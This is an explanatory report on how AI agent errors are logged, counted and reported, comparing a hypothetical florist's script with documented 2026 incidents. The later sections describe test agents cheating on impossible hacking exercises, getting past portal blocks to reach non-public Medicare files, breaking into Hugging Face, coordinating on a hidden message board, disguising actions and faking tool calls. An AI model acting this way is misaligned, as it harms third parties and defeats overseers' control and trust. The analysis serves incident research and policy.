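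The usual first reply to the privacy objection is that a provider can publish only totals. It can also use differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a statistic to hide whether any one customer is in it. In a normal month, about 190 of the 2,000 shops experience the failure, and if the failure rate doubles, about 363 do. With each shop counted once and a fairly strict setting (a privacy parameter, ε, of 0.1), the noise would typically shift the published number by about 14, so the doubling would still be obvious. But the noise would hide a fault that affected three shops, so protecting small operators' privacy this way also hides some of their problems.

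Investigators sometimes need more than totals. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both the number of records investigators receive and the detail in each. After an alarm about wrong units, an investigator might receive 50 relevant runs with the names removed, and would get the names only by convincing an independent adjudicator that they were necessary. As a precedent, the US regulator of futures markets collects identifying information only on traders whose positions exceed a certain size. A similar threshold for agents would exempt the florist, but it would also miss her errors.

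A data trust could control the records instead of the provider. Its representatives, who answer to the users, would decide who may see the data and for what purpose. A florists' association could run one for its members, and might realise sooner than an AI company that a shop counts in bunches. Somebody would have to pay for the trust, though, and Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality. Storing every shop's orders centrally would also create another target for data thieves.

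For most small agents, it would be simpler for the provider to keep tallies and the shop to keep the full text. After an alarm, the affected shops could check their own logs, so nobody else would need to read the cards. This would work only for shops that had turned on logging, which the florist hasn't.

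## What do incident reports catch, and who must file them?

Logs and tallies stay with the company that keeps them, so outsiders learn about an agent's error only if somebody tells them. Several organisations collect these accounts in public records. The records include only errors that someone noticed and made public, so they miss most of those an agent makes in a small business such as a flower shop.

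| Record | Where its entries come from | What one entry stands for | Would it include the florist's roses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mainly news reports | One incident, with links to the reports | Only if a journalist wrote about them |
| OECD's AI incident monitor | News articles, which software groups and labels | One news story | Only if a journalist wrote about them |
| Agent Incident Registry | Public disclosures by companies, researchers, courts and the press | One event, campaign or security flaw | Only if somebody published evidence |
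| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts on X, formerly Twitter | One incident, however many people posted about it | Probably not, because it tries to leave out ordinary mistakes |

### News reports

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but the database draws heavily on the press. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new entries from May to July 2026, about 49 a month. They cover every kind of AI. One entry from September concerns a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing.

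The numbers also depend on when the editors process an event. They added 101 entries from August to October 2025, and Atherton (2025) notes that some of those events had surfaced late or had waited to be processed. The increase from 101 to 148 could therefore reflect more incidents, more press coverage or faster editing.

Journalists choose stories that are interesting, not necessarily ones that are common. They would report that an agent deleted a database, but not that one wrongly refused a thousand flower orders. The AI Incident Database noted in a 2025 roundup that some deepfake operations get less sustained scrutiny than high-visibility events, though their cumulative impact is substantial. The same is probably true of small agents' errors.

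An incident total can depend heavily on what counts as one entry, as the OECD's monitor shows. In March 2026, newspapers covered a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of nearly 700 incidents. The monitor groups them all under one entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*. The cancelled booking at the Melbourne gym, in which one person lost a place on a waiting list, also has an entry, so it adds as much to the total as the whole study.

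The entry for the study lists 15 articles, about half of them from Greek news sites. All 15 were about the same research, but the monitor's AI labelled 14 as describing an incident, in which harm had occurred, and one as describing a hazard, in which harm might occur. A later batch of more than 300 incidents also appears as a single entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The monitor is a reasonable way to follow news about AI, but its totals are unsuitable for counting agents' errors.

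### Public disclosures

The Agent Incident Registry applies stricter rules. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, academic papers and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left the registry's 487 records. Each record needs a working link and an exact quotation that supports it, and the team set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support. The team acknowledges that a quotation proves only that somebody made the claim.

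One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second checked all 487 records. The second person could see the original labels, so the check may have caught slips, but it doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed independently.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| An AI system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
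| Someone disclosed a security flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated a problem | 86 | 3 |

The second row is the relevant one for unintended errors, but only 38 of its 92 records concern generative AI that took the action itself. Of those 38, 34 involved real harm. Another 44 records appear to be about physical machines that don't use generative AI, and in the remaining 10 the AI wasn't the one that acted. The catalogue covers disclosures from 2022 to early September 2026, so it has 38 such failures for almost five years, compared with about 200 a month for the 2,000 imaginary florists.

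In the table, 95 per cent of agent failures without an attacker did harm, but the true share is probably lower because people rarely publish harmless failures. Suppose agents make 10,000 harmless errors and 100 harmful ones, and the public hears about 5 of the harmless ones and 87 of the harmful ones. A catalogue would then contain 92 errors, of which 95 per cent did harm, although the true share was about 1 per cent.

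Kumar and colleagues refuse to infer failure rates, both for this reason and because the denominator is missing. They also tested how much their figures depend on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which generative AI acted, 24 per cent involved real harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and without it the share rises to 31 per cent. Without the ten largest sources, it rises to 40 per cent. An analyst could therefore make agents look safer or more dangerous just by choosing the sources.

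Comparing overlapping lists, which gave an estimate of hidden coding agents, also can't be used to estimate how many errors never reached any source. The team found many events in more than one source, but these sources copy from one another and nobody sampled them at random. For example, two databases may both list the PocketOS deletion because they relied on the same news story.

Kumar and colleagues work at the software company Anaconda and disclose that it sells agent-security products. Such a company benefits when agents seem risky, and the team concedes that this conflict of interest could affect what they collected and how they labelled the records. Sceptical readers can at least check each case using the links and quotations.

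The catalogue is more useful for finding gaps in existing tests. The team compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker's hidden instruction. An agent could therefore pass them all and still make an error such as mistaking bunches for stems.

### Posts by users

The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute, doesn't wait for a journalist or researcher to write something. For its first study, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for screenshots and shared chats. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction. The search had four steps:

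1. Software collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI along with a word for scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420. The paper's summary calls these transcripts, but at this stage they were only posts that might contain evidence.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
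4. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents.

Two people rated 52 posts to check the scoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined judgement at 0.77. These results are encouraging for such a difficult judgement, but the sample is small. Also, 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion, so requiring a 6 would have reduced the count to 182.

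The main result was a 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents. People were also talking about AI more, so the researchers compared the rise with two measures of how much people discussed AI.

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
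| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

If incidents had only kept pace with the posts that passed screening, they would have risen from 65 to about 111, so growing discussion doesn't seem to explain most of the rise. But the comparison doesn't account for the number of agents in use, and several popular ones, including OpenClaw, came out during those five months. If people ran three times as many agents, the remaining rise could have occurred without each agent misbehaving more often. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention this possibility and add that users may have become more likely to post good evidence.

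The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to findings shared with the Guardian and cited in The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,600 for the year so far.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with a steady rise. The first study found about 10 incidents a day in its last 32 days, and 300 in July would be just under 10 a day. If the Observatory still counted the same way, July was roughly back at the level of February and March after a much quieter June. If it had changed how it defined or searched for incidents, the two figures aren't comparable. AI agents also attacked the software site Hugging Face in July, and the publicity may have made people more willing to post about their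 own agents.

The Observatory deliberately discards mundane errors, the kind of failure that small operators are likely to see most. This makes sense for a project about scheming, but it is a more basic limitation for tracking unintended errors. The Observatory instructs its scoring model to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors, which score too low to count. A post about the florist's roses would probably get a 1, the score for noise.

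The Observatory records some errors anyway. In one case, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs and client work. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved some files when it hadn't, and the user lost the data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that limited ability may explain several of the most harmful incidents better than scheming does. The Observatory can therefore supply examples of errors, but its incident count doesn't measure how many errors occur.

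The press misses many incidents. The AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of the 698 incidents, presumably because most involved code, did limited damage and made poor news stories.

### Who never appears

Most people whose reports the Observatory found are software developers, according to Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). They use agents heavily, recognise odd behaviour, and often work in a window they can screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list groups likely to be missing, including professionals bound by confidentiality, less technical users and anyone without an X account. Agents in healthcare, education and government may also be under-represented.

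Incident reports can also miss an error like the one the florist's script made, because neither the florist nor her customer has a reason to post about it. The script runs unattended and has no chat window, so she has nothing to screenshot unless she asks the freelancer to add a log. The customer who wanted three dozen roses received only a polite refusal.

Affected third parties are also missing, though they are often the people best placed to object. Someone who was left off a rota or quoted the wrong price may never learn that an agent was involved.

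Language adds to the imbalance, because Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on English summaries for some cases from other countries. A mistake by an agent that handles orders for a bakery in Lisbon could be reported in the local paper and still not reach the Registry.

Programmers would dominate these records even if agents in flower shops failed just as often, so the records are weak evidence that agents mainly delete files, leak data and disobey programmers. A reader of the records would still draw that conclusion, and it may be partly true.

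### What an investigator would ask for

A public record usually describes what happened but not why. Ezell and colleagues would have incident reports include basic details, such as the model's version, and have companies keep sensitive material, such as full logs, in case an investigator asks for it.

Their recommendations are for developers and for companies that offer agents as a service. A florist has no safety team or system for filing incidents, but other companies keep some of the evidence for her.

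| Evidence | Where it might be | Would the florist have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's email | Her mailbox | Yes, unless she deleted it |
| Her standing instructions | The script | The current version, but perhaps not last week's |
| The stock figures before and after | The spreadsheet's edit history | Probably |
| The model's reasoning and tool requests | The model provider's logs, for a limited time | No |
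| The exact version of the model | The script or the provider's records | Perhaps only a general name |
| Changes to the scaffolding | The freelancer's computer | Only if the freelancer kept them |
| Errors from the tools | Nowhere, if the script doesn't save them | No |

The first and third rows might be enough to explain the error with the roses. If the florist compared the email with the edit history, she would find an order for 24 and a change from 30 to 6, and would realise that the 30 meant bunches. This would take her about ten minutes if she suspected the sheet. But the evidence wouldn't prove that the agent, rather than her assistant, had typed the 6.

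The freelancer could also try to repeat the error by putting 30 back in a copy of the sheet and sending the script the same email 20 times. If it writes 6 nearly every time, the sheet is the likely problem. If it writes 6 only once, the model is probably unreliable at this task. The test costs very little but works properly only with the same model, instructions and settings. Ezell and colleagues therefore want reports to include details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

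She would need the provider's help to see the model's original reasoning. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Thirty days would be long enough to investigate roses that wilt within a week, but not a tax return mistake discovered the following spring. An honest error doesn't breach the usage policies, so its records wouldn't be kept for the longer period.

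The provider would also have to find the right request among a great many. OpenAI's feedback form lets a user include a conversation's ID so that the company can look up the log. The florist's script could save the ID that comes back with each reply. This takes one line of code and stores no customer data, so it may be the easiest way for a small operator to make a later investigation possible.

### Lessons without rates

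NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has long collected voluntary reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. When several people report the same event, NASA combines their reports into one incident. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA says the reports can't be used to estimate how often such events happen or to establish a stable trend.

The reports are still useful. If a pilot reports that two similar signs led her onto the wrong taxiway, the airport can replace a sign without knowing how many other pilots misread it. Similarly, if a florist reported that an agent mistook bunches for stems, other shops could add a unit to the column header right away, however common the mistake is.

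Such a lesson depends on the report explaining how the error came about. Ezell and colleagues describe a scheme that aviation investigators use to look for causes at four levels, from the final mistake up to the organisation. For the roses, it might produce the following:

- Unsafe act: the agent subtracted stems from bunches.
- Conditions that made it likely: the column had no unit.
- Supervision: nobody compared the sheet with the buckets.
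- Organisation: the florist paid for the script to be written but not for anyone to maintain it.

An entry that said only "AI agent refuses customer" would not lead to any of these corrections. Ezell and colleagues similarly complain that existing AI incident databases mostly record broad categories, such as the industry and the type of harm. Two accidents can share all of these and still need different fixes.

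Near misses are especially valuable because nobody has been hurt and people may be more willing to discuss them. If the florist spots a wrong number before the agent sends an email, she learns nearly as much as she would from losing a customer. Tommy Shaffer Shane, whose think tank runs the Observatory, wants technology companies to disclose near misses and low-severity incidents as well as serious ones, according to Arab 48. Small operators could also file such reports, but they would need somewhere to send them and a reason to make the effort.

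### Who has to report by law

Some legal duties to report AI incidents depend on the developer, particularly its size or how powerful its models are, while others depend on what people use the AI for. The table covers two articles of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, and two American state laws.

| Law | Who has to report | Trigger | Would it reach the florist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | The model | No, though it may reach her model provider |
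| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The use | Not for flower orders |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The model and the developer's size | No |

The three laws that apply to developers don't cover someone who merely calls a model. They also concern much more serious events than a mistaken refusal. A model provider might have to report that its model had contributed to a disaster, but not that a florist's agent had misread a column, even if the provider somehow found out.

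Article 73, by contrast, can apply to a small operator who changes what the agent does. Suppose the florist's shop is in Lyon, and she has the freelancer adapt the agent to rank job applicants. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. It also counts someone as a provider if they have a system built and put it into service under their own name, even for their own use. When these rules take effect, the florist could have the same basic reporting duty as a large software company. If she bought a finished recruitment system instead, its maker would be the provider, and her main duty would be to alert the maker and the authorities to a serious incident.

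Even then, she would have to report only serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent unlawfully rejecting applicants because of their religion could qualify, but one losing an application because the attachment was too large probably wouldn't, even though the applicant might have missed out on a job.

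Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the Act sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days, and consider this too slow for emergencies in which officials might need information within minutes. The length of the deadline hardly matters for failures that go unnoticed, because under Article 73 the deadline starts to run when the provider becomes aware of the incident. It would never start for a florist who doesn't notice that her agent rejects certain applicants.

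Small operators may also struggle to write the reports. Ezell and colleagues cite a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models that asked for the chain of events and an analysis of root causes. They point out that the EU hadn't yet explained how to do this analysis. A large developer can hire people to work it out. If regulators expected similar reports from operators covered by Article 73, a freelancer with no logs could do little more than guess at what happened and why.

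### Would wider duties help?

Requiring every operator to report every error could close the gap, but most reports would describe lost orders and wrong dates, and the few about something dangerous could easily wait in the same queue. Suppose a country has a million small operators whose agents fail as often as the florist's, about once every ten months. If they recognised and reported all the failures, the authorities would receive 100,000 reports a month. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 25,000 hours, the work of roughly 170 full-time staff.

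A broad duty to report could also discourage people from checking for errors. The florist can report only errors that she knows about, so the easiest way to comply is not to check. If she keeps logs and reads 25 runs a month, she will find more errors, file more forms and give a dissatisfied customer more evidence to use against her. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability already discourages organisations from documenting incidents. A law that put a greater burden on businesses that check would probably reduce how much anyone learned about these errors.

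But purely voluntary reporting has its own biases, as the records above show, and some errors are too serious for reporting to be optional. A sensible compromise would be to require reports wherever a mistake can do substantial harm, whatever the operator's size. A two-person firm whose agent sets medication reminders for 50 patients should arguably have to report a dangerous mistake, while a large chain whose agent recommends ribbons should not have to report its agent's errors. Article 73 follows similar logic, but a regulator could add uses such as payroll and keep the form to one page.

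Companies that sell agents or agent-building platforms to many small operators could also share the duty to report. If 300 shops complain to the same platform about wrong quantities, the platform can file one report with better information than any single shop has. The platform might dismiss the complaints as user error, so the law could require it to report the number of complaints even when it disputes the cause. These reports would not cover home-made scripts.

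The Observatory's proposals concentrate on AI companies. According to Arab 48, it wants the British government to require them to monitor for serious incidents and report them. It also wants the government to have emergency powers, which could include temporarily limiting some AI services. Those measures address loss of control, and there is a good case for starting with companies that have the staff and the data. Small operators' errors would mostly stay outside the reporting system, as they do now.

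For incidents below the threshold, protected voluntary reporting seems more promising. In American aviation, pilots can send reports to NASA, which can ask them to be candid because it doesn't license or punish them and removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. A similar system for agents could promise that a regulator wouldn't use a report against the person who sent it, except in cases of deliberate or serious harm. That promise shouldn't affect customers' right to compensation, because businesses could then avoid paying what they owe by filing a report.

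Unlike a pilot, however, who can lose her licence, the florist needs no licence to run an agent and currently faces no fine for a wrong number in a spreadsheet, so a promise not to punish her offers her almost nothing. She would be more likely to report the problem if she got something useful back, such as a reply the next day saying that other shops had seen the same mistake and that adding "bunches of ten" to the column header had fixed it.

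## Are large systems' failures easier to track in practice?

A large AI company has logs, security staff and a well-known name, so its agents' failures should be easier to track than those of a florist's agent. Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence on this. In the two best documented, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI eventually traced both break-ins to its own agents, but it was slow to notice them.

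### Two break-ins

In July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents in what it believed was an isolated environment, without some of the safeguards its customers' agents have. Some of the exercises were impossible, and agents that couldn't solve them looked for ways to cheat. They found a route to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for useful information about the exercises.

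METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The other break-in became known later, although it happened earlier, on 18 June. An OpenAI agent was researching Australia's public spending on medicine when a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer, blocked some of its requests. The agent got around the blocks and reached files that weren't public. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information.

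| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| The affected organisation noticed | Within days, before 16 July | Not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents | 20 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI told the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public heard of the break-in | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the prime minister |
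| The public heard that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 21 July | 24 September |

The July dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the discovery date for the Medicare incident. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI then emailed a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws. Services Australia, which runs the portal, told the national cyber security centre five days later.

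The email came 84 days after the Medicare break-in. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for the first 54 days, and for the next 30 it knew but hadn't told the agency. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

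Anthropic had this problem too. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company's models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, so the public learned of the earliest one about three months or more after it happened.

### Noticing

Several of OpenAI's alarms went off before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were exchanging messages, but decided they didn't need to stop the test.

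On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server that supplied them with software packages. The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline, fixed the flaws they had found, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

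In the earlier illustration, a well-staffed operator recognised 70 per cent of the errors somebody looked at. At OpenAI, the agents left plenty of traces and trained people looked at them, but nobody recognised how serious the problem was, so more alarms wouldn't necessarily have helped.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself, using software in which a language model sorts security alerts. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. PocketOS, a small company, found out much faster that its database had been deleted, because its service stopped working.

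Neither OpenAI nor the government agency noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. The portal had refused the agent's requests, but nobody at the agency saw that the agent had got past the refusals. The government's investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to search its old records.

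That search is the clearest advantage a large operator had. If the florist's script had got into the Medicare portal in June, she would have had no logs to search in August and no reason to look, so the agency would presumably still not know.

A large operator can also afford to improve its monitoring. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that an alarm now sounds if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that this allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied that incident in detail when it made the estimate, so the monitoring might do less well on new kinds of failure.

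### Linking

Hugging Face recovered more than 17,000 events from the attack but couldn't tell from them who was responsible, or even which model the agents used. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI admitted its models' role five days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

The two companies made the connection almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff were investigating a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems when they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its attacker had used them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that appeared in OpenAI's investigation. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental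 attack*.

So the link depended on two sets of records and on people at both companies examining them in the same week. The florist and her wholesaler would have neither. The wholesaler might have kept a record of the visits when her agent filled 40 baskets with white roses, but the florist had nothing to compare it with.

Linking actions to particular agents was also difficult within OpenAI, because many agents used the same login for the package server. The florist has the same problem when her agent uses her login, but OpenAI also had transcripts of what each agent had done. METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the run that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

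Once the link existed, OpenAI's prominence helped, because Albanese could raise the Medicare breach with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and a parliamentary committee could question Kwon. Nobody could question the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, because the operator remained anonymous.

### Reconstructing

OpenAI had developed the models, run them on its own systems and set the agents to work, so its records included the agents' instructions, written reasoning and actions. In the florist's case, such records are spread across several companies or don't exist. METR's three investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files, plus about 1,300 transcripts. They spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which the company supplied free.

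Even these records had gaps. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, and many were missing small parts. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the message board during the week it studied. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded tool calls, though only as small experiments that were easy to spot.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR had other agents analyse them. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had misled its investigators.

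The published accounts also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions to the exercises. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because better protection for the answers would do little to stop an agent from studying the scorer.

The florist's error is simple by comparison, and she could explain it in minutes once she suspected the stock sheet. If her script kept logs, she could read a month's 500 runs in 25 hours, at three minutes each, without an AI agent to summarise them. A small agent's error may well be easier to reconstruct than a large laboratory's, if somebody has kept the evidence.

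The affected organisation's own records matter too. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours, but first had to switch to an open model on its own hardware because commercial models would not process material that looked like an attack. When it announced the break-in, it didn't yet know whether the agents had reached customers' data. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account that narrowed the customer content involved to five datasets.

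Few florists could do this, and perhaps few companies of any size. A commenter on Hugging Face's website suggested that most organisations that run agents would find out no more than "something odd happened in July". That is only an opinion, but it fits the Salt Labs survey, in which few respondents could consistently trace an agent's full path.

METR considers its investigation brief. According to The Decoder, a full investigation, which would also look for the causes in a model's training, could take weeks or months.

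### Counting

OpenAI knew which exercises it had given its agents, so it could compare the runs that went wrong with those that didn't. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22 per cent. Yet these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Per exercise, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the rest:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

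This suggests removing impossible tasks or letting agents report them as impossible. The florist has too few runs to find such a pattern unless the fault is very common.

Outsiders can't do the same calculation for the agents themselves. METR reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, but says only that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands". If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 per cent of the agents used it. OpenAI presumably has the exact figure.

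Counting incidents is harder than counting runs, even for a company with complete logs. At first, Australian ministers believed that the agents' visits to three other government websites were entirely normal. By the inquiry on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government websites, including non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents and was still reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

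Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. If it reviewed 300 million and its search recognised every breach, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 100 million, by the rule of three. If the search recognised only one breach in ten, the limit would be 1 in 10 million. Anthropic can't tell how many breaches it missed unless it tests the search on known cases.

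A count from one company is also weak evidence about the others. METR notes that other companies' agents have used improvised message boards too, and points to an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests. Judging how common such boards are across the industry requires knowing how many laboratories have looked for them.

### How far the comparison goes

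The incidents at OpenAI involved agents being trained or tested, not agents working for customers. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards in the hacking tests to measure the models' full abilities. In its preliminary experiments, the system that reviews risky actions in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. If so, failures in everyday use might be less dramatic, and OpenAI might notice them sooner.

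Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task, which puts their behaviour closer to what Shah and colleagues call misalignment than to an ordinary mistake. Some looked for ways to disguise what they had done, which made their actions harder to follow than an honest error about bunches and stems. But an intrusion triggers security alarms, unlike a wrong number in a spreadsheet. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about how well OpenAI would track agent failures that don't trigger alarms.

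The comparison is also limited to incidents that someone discovered, and the Medicare breach was nearly missed. Large companies may have many similar breaches in logs that nobody has searched, and small operators may have many that were never logged. Nobody can infer from the published cases which group has more undiscovered breaches, or even whether either has any.

The effect of size is also hard to separate from other differences. OpenAI had more records and staff than the florist, but it also ran far more agents and gave them much harder tasks. A small firm with good logs might track failures better than a large one without good logs.

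### Reasons to worry less about small agents

Most errors by small agents are cheap. If each of the 200 monthly failures among the 2,000 shops costs a $50 order, the total is $10,000 a month. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age, or about $10,000 every half hour. Investigating each lost order in the same way would not be worth the money.

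The total can still be large if there are enough operators. A million small operators whose agents failed at the same rate would together lose $5 million a month, although no single loss would be big enough to start an investigation. A small operator's errors can also be serious. The damage depended more on what each agent could access than on who ran it. PocketOS was small, but its agent could delete the company's live database, while Australia's deputy prime minister described the impact of the Medicare breach as "relatively minor".

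Small operators are often close to the people their agents affect. A florist's regular customers can phone or visit the shop, whereas a statistics agency in Canberra has no obvious reason to contact OpenAI. In Advani's simulations, false claims of success were rarest where the customer could check the result, which is some indirect evidence that this closeness helps.

But customers can complain only about errors they can see. The customer who wanted three dozen roses could have complained if she had seen them through the shop window, but not if she had ordered from home. The stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list was directly affected but had no sign that an agent had caused it.

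The case for independence is stronger. The agents at OpenAI shared a server, so they could pass on passwords and methods, divide up the work and join an attack that another agent had started. The scripts of 1,200 florists have no shared server. Keeping agents separate limits the harm a single failure can do, though agents that share a model may still make the same mistake.

Separate failures are also harder to notice. The agents at OpenAI crashed a server because so many of them were using it at once, and the crash led staff to the compromised administrator accounts. If the same number of agents had misbehaved in 1,200 different flower shops, no server would have crashed, and each florist would have seen at most one odd event.

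A large operator might also conceal its failures, because it has more to lose. Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under American computer crime law, and the prospect of charges could plausibly make another company keep quiet. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 30 days before it told anyone in Australia. OpenAI also decided which dates METR could investigate, and it could redact non-public information from METR's findings.

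METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it considered how its choices might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. All of this shows how much the public depends on what the operator chooses to share, but not that OpenAI tried to hide either break-in. Kwon has apologised for the delay.

Still, a secret is harder to keep in a large company. People familiar with the investigation talked to journalists, and Hugging Face had its own records and had already published an account. The florist has no colleagues who might talk and no committee to question her. Most of the time she wouldn't know about an error, let alone need to conceal it.

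There is good evidence that large operators can have more data than they can handle. OpenAI is using about 7,000 graphics processors to review some 50 petabytes of records. With so much to search, it had the evidence of the Medicare breach for 54 days before finding it. A small operator such as the florist, whose logs would come to 10 megabytes a month, could read all of them if it kept them. OpenAI's search was late but did find the breach, which no search could have done if the records had never been kept.

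### A fairer comparison

The quickest way to learn more would be to ask the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has told about incidents whether they had already noticed the agent and, if so, whether they knew whose it was. Hugging Face had noticed and the Medicare portal's operator hadn't, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate. If only 10 of the 100 had noticed, affected organisations would be a poor source of reports about anyone's agents, including those of small operators.

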